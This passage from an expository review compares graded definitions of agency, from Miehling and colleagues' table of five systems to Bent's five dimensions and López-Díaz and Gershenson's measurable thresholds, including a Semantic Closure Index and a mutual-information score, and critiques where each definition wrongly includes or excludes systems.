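- Modelling outcomes: as correlations (association), as the effects of actions (intervention), or as what would have happened otherwise (counterfactual).
- Adapting: by responding to context (contextual), by updating the policy's parameters (parametric), or by rethinking how to learn (reflective).

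They grade five examples:

| System | Generating actions | Modelling outcomes | Adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Reactive | None | None |
| Language model | Stateful | Association | Contextual |
| Autonomous car | Stateful | Intervention | Contextual |
| Robotic gripper | Stateful | Intervention | Parametric |
| Human | Epistemic | Counterfactual | Reflective |

Each system in this order scores at least as high on every dimension as the one before it. The three dimensions therefore produce a single ranking of these examples, in which a robotic gripper is more of an agent than a language model. This is hard to accept because the gripper only picks up objects, and it happens because none of the dimensions measures how many different goals a system can pursue. The grade for language models' grasp of outcomes also looks too low. The experiments in *AdaExploreBench* showed that some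 models can now learn a hidden rule by trying actions and observing the results, which requires more than recording correlations.

A graded definition still needs a minimum. Miehling and colleagues say their definition excludes the thermostat because a thermostat can't adapt, so a system must have all three abilities to some degree. Their definition therefore wrongly excludes a chess program with the rules built in, as Kenton and colleagues' does, even though the program models the effects of its moves very well.

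Bent combines the two approaches by grading the systems that meet the minimum requirements. The five dimensions are interaction with the environment, complexity of goals, consistency over time, learning, and autonomy, and each has a threshold, an intermediate and an advanced level. Grading is more informative about the vacuum cleaner, which does fairly well on autonomy and consistency over time but poorly on learning. However, Bent assigns the grades by judgement and leaves ways of measuring them to future research.

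### Thresholds with laboratory signatures

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, go furthest towards specifying measurements. They distinguish four conditions:

- Autonomy: the system produces and maintains the structures it needs to continue existing.
- Goal-directedness: its organisation steers it towards states in which it can survive.
- Agency: it changes how it interacts with its environment because of an internal anticipation of what may happen.
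- Open-endedness: it can create new kinds of sensing, acting and valuing, instead of choosing among existing ones.

They describe the conditions in one place as nested thresholds, but mostly as a partial order. Each condition builds on the previous one along the usual biological route, but some systems don't follow that route. A machine might anticipate very well without being autonomous, for example, and it would then rank neither above nor below a simple cell.

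López-Díaz and Gershenson think the definition of Barandiaran and colleagues is too permissive, because flames, hurricanes and thermostats can all maintain a stable state. The thermostat seems an unfair example, because its norm comes from its designer. Their own, stricter definition requires an agent to maintain itself and to produce its own means of anticipating the future.

One proposal uses six measures, and agency requires high scores on three of them together. The first, the Semantic Closure Index, concerns "interpreters", the parts that connect a signal to its effect, such as a receptor in a cell. The index is the share of interpreters that the system maintains itself and that make a difference when an experimenter disturbs them, with each interpreter weighted by its importance for survival. Suppose a cell depends on three interpreters with weights 5, 3 and 2. If the cell maintains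 the first two, and disturbing either one makes a difference, but the experimenter supplies the third, the index is (5 + 3)/10 = 0.8.

The second measure concerns sensing and acting. If S stands for sensing, A for action, I for the system's internal state and V for its chances of survival, the score after a delay Δ is

½ [I(Sₜ; Aₜ₊Δ | Iₜ, Vₜ) + I(Aₜ; Sₜ₊Δ | Iₜ, Vₜ)],

where I with a semicolon inside the brackets is mutual information. Because this is an average, it can be positive even if information passes in only one direction. If sensing provides 2 bits about later action, and action provides none about later sensing, the score is 1 bit. López-Díaz and Gershenson acknowledge that engineered control systems can score highly too, so they require interventions to confirm the influence, and evidence that the system maintains its own sensors and means of acting.

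The third measure tests for anticipation with two numbers. The first is how much knowing the system's internal state improves predictions of its survival. The second is how much worse the system does when an experimenter disrupts that state, compared with a similar disruption elsewhere. Both must be high, because a state can predict survival even if the system doesn't use it. Researchers who find a plan in a network with a probe also have to edit it for this reason, so this measure overlaps considerably with the edit test.

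The theory at least makes definite predictions about difficult cases. In 2025 Katla and colleagues reported synthetic polymer compartments that grow and reproduce without any living parts. López-Díaz and Gershenson predict that these will score low on the first and third measures and so will not count as agents. A conventional machine might be very skilled, but it would score low on the first measure because designers supply its sensors and its standard of success. The theory therefore wrongly excludes the integral controller, the Sokoban network and most language-model agents, much as Barandiaran and colleagues do. It is harder to say which systems the theory wrongly admits, because it sets no minimum scores and nobody has yet applied all the measures to the same set of systems.

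López-Díaz and Gershenson hold that no single measure is sufficient and that the best evidence is agreement among several. But the reasoning in the numerical example implies that agreement is strong evidence only if the measures can go wrong independently. The three measures for agency all depend on the same decisions about which variables are internal and which count as sensing or acting. If an experimenter puts a receptor on the wrong side of the boundary, all three may be wrong together. López-Díaz and Gershenson partly guard against this by asking experimenters to repeat the analysis with other plausible boundaries and timescales, and to report how much the results change.
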